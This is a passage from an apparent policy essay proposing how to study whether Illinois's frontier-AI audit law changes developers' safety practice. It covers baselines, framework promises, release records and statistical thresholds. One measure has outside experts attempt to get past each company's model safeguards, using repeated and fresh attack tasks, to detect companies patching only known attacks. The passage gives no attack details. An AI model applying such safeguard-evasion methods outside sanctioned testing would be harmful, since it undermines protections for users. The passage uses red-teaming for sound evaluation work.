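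The experts would also require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency. A demonstration is harder to fake than a policy, so this would be worth testing before companies have time to prepare. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his statement quoted in Lost Coast Outpost doesn't mention auditors. Companies will see any bill long before it takes effect, so an analyst would need to record what they can do now.

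### A plan for studying the Illinois audits

Illinois is the best place for a full study, because its law has passed and the first audits are still a year away. From January 1, 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to comply, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

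*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. Industry groups called the requirement premature because there were no certified auditors or settled methods. The center replies that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop them. That seems right, but the delay also gives companies about eighteen months from the signing to revise their frameworks so that the audit is easier to pass. A study of the next revisions should therefore look for such changes first.

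The six companies that signed the accord should have outside auditors by the start of 2027. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so they may have none until Illinois requires them a year later, assuming the law covers both companies. If outside auditors improve safety practice, the six should improve during 2027 and the other two during 2028. There are 28 ways to choose two companies from eight, so if all six improved more than both of the others in 2027, the p-value would be 1/28, or about 0.04. That figure is somewhat too low, because the companies chose whether to sign. Developers below the revenue threshold are a third group, and they should improve in neither year unless something else is affecting everyone. They are only a loose comparison, because few of them train models as capable as the largest companies' models.

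The baseline would use records from the first half of 2026, which predate both the signing of the Illinois law and the accord, although companies could already anticipate the Illinois bill. The analyst would save every framework in force at that time and list each promise that an outsider could check. Measurements that need a working model would start in January 2027, before the new auditors have had time to do much, and be repeated every January until 2030.

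**Measures.** Three would carry most of the weight:

- *Promises.* Two people working separately mark whether each promise from 2026 is still in the framework, has become vaguer or has gone.
- *Safeguards.* Skilled outsiders try to get past the safeguards on each company's main public model, with the same tools and hours every year. The analyst prepares 200 tasks in advance and draws 50 at random for January 2027. In each later year the outsiders repeat those 50 and try 50 more from the pool. A company can find the old attacks in its own logs and block them one by one, but it can't do that with new ones. Because chance decides which tasks come first, the new ones should be about as hard as the old.
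- *Releases.* The analyst draws one release per company each year and checks its dated records to see whether the tests came before the decision and whether any finding changed it.

The auditors' published reports must include recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026), so the analyst can also count how many a company has carried out a year later. But the company hires the auditor, so somebody independent should repeat a random fifth of the auditor's checks, as engineers did in Gujarat. Illinois also requires an anonymous channel for staff concerns, with quarterly summaries for directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The analyst could survey staff anonymously about whether reports through that channel changed anything.

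The analyst would set the thresholds before the first measurement. The ones below are arbitrary, but they allow for chance. If safeguards block about 80% of attacks, the difference in block rate between two sets of 50 independent tasks has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a gap of less than 10 points but is very unlikely to produce one of more than 30.

| Measure | Counts for substance | Counts for ceremony |
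|---|---|---|
| Promises from 2026 | At least 90% kept or made stricter | More than a quarter removed or made vaguer |
| Attacks blocked, new tasks compared with repeated ones | Less than 10 points lower | More than 30 points lower |
| Records of the chosen release | Tests came first, and staff acted on serious findings | Tests came after the decision, or serious findings changed nothing |

The analyst would call a company's practice substantive or ceremonial only if it showed at least two of the three results in the corresponding column, including the one on releases. Lost promises alone wouldn't be enough, because the fines give even a careful company's lawyers a reason to remove them. A small gap on the safeguard tasks wouldn't be enough either, because weak safeguards might block few attacks of either kind, so the analyst should also require a minimum success rate on the new tasks.

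The study would classify a company as substantive if it does well in 2027 and equally well in 2030, even though the law did not change that company's practice. A company that fails the expensive items at first and improves steadily may have been sincere but short of specialists, so the study would not classify it until 2030. A result would support neither side if the smaller developers changed just as much, or if the repeated checks contradicted the auditor's findings.

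An outside researcher could examine the companies' promises without anyone's permission. Testing the safeguards would probably require the companies' consent, because terms of use often forbid attacking them. Getting the release records would require consent or a legal order. Illinois requires developers to keep some unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so the state might still be able to check some of a company's claims in 2030. Saving the current frameworks and publishing the predictions would take little time or money, but somebody would have to do both before the six companies' first deadline on December 31, 2026.
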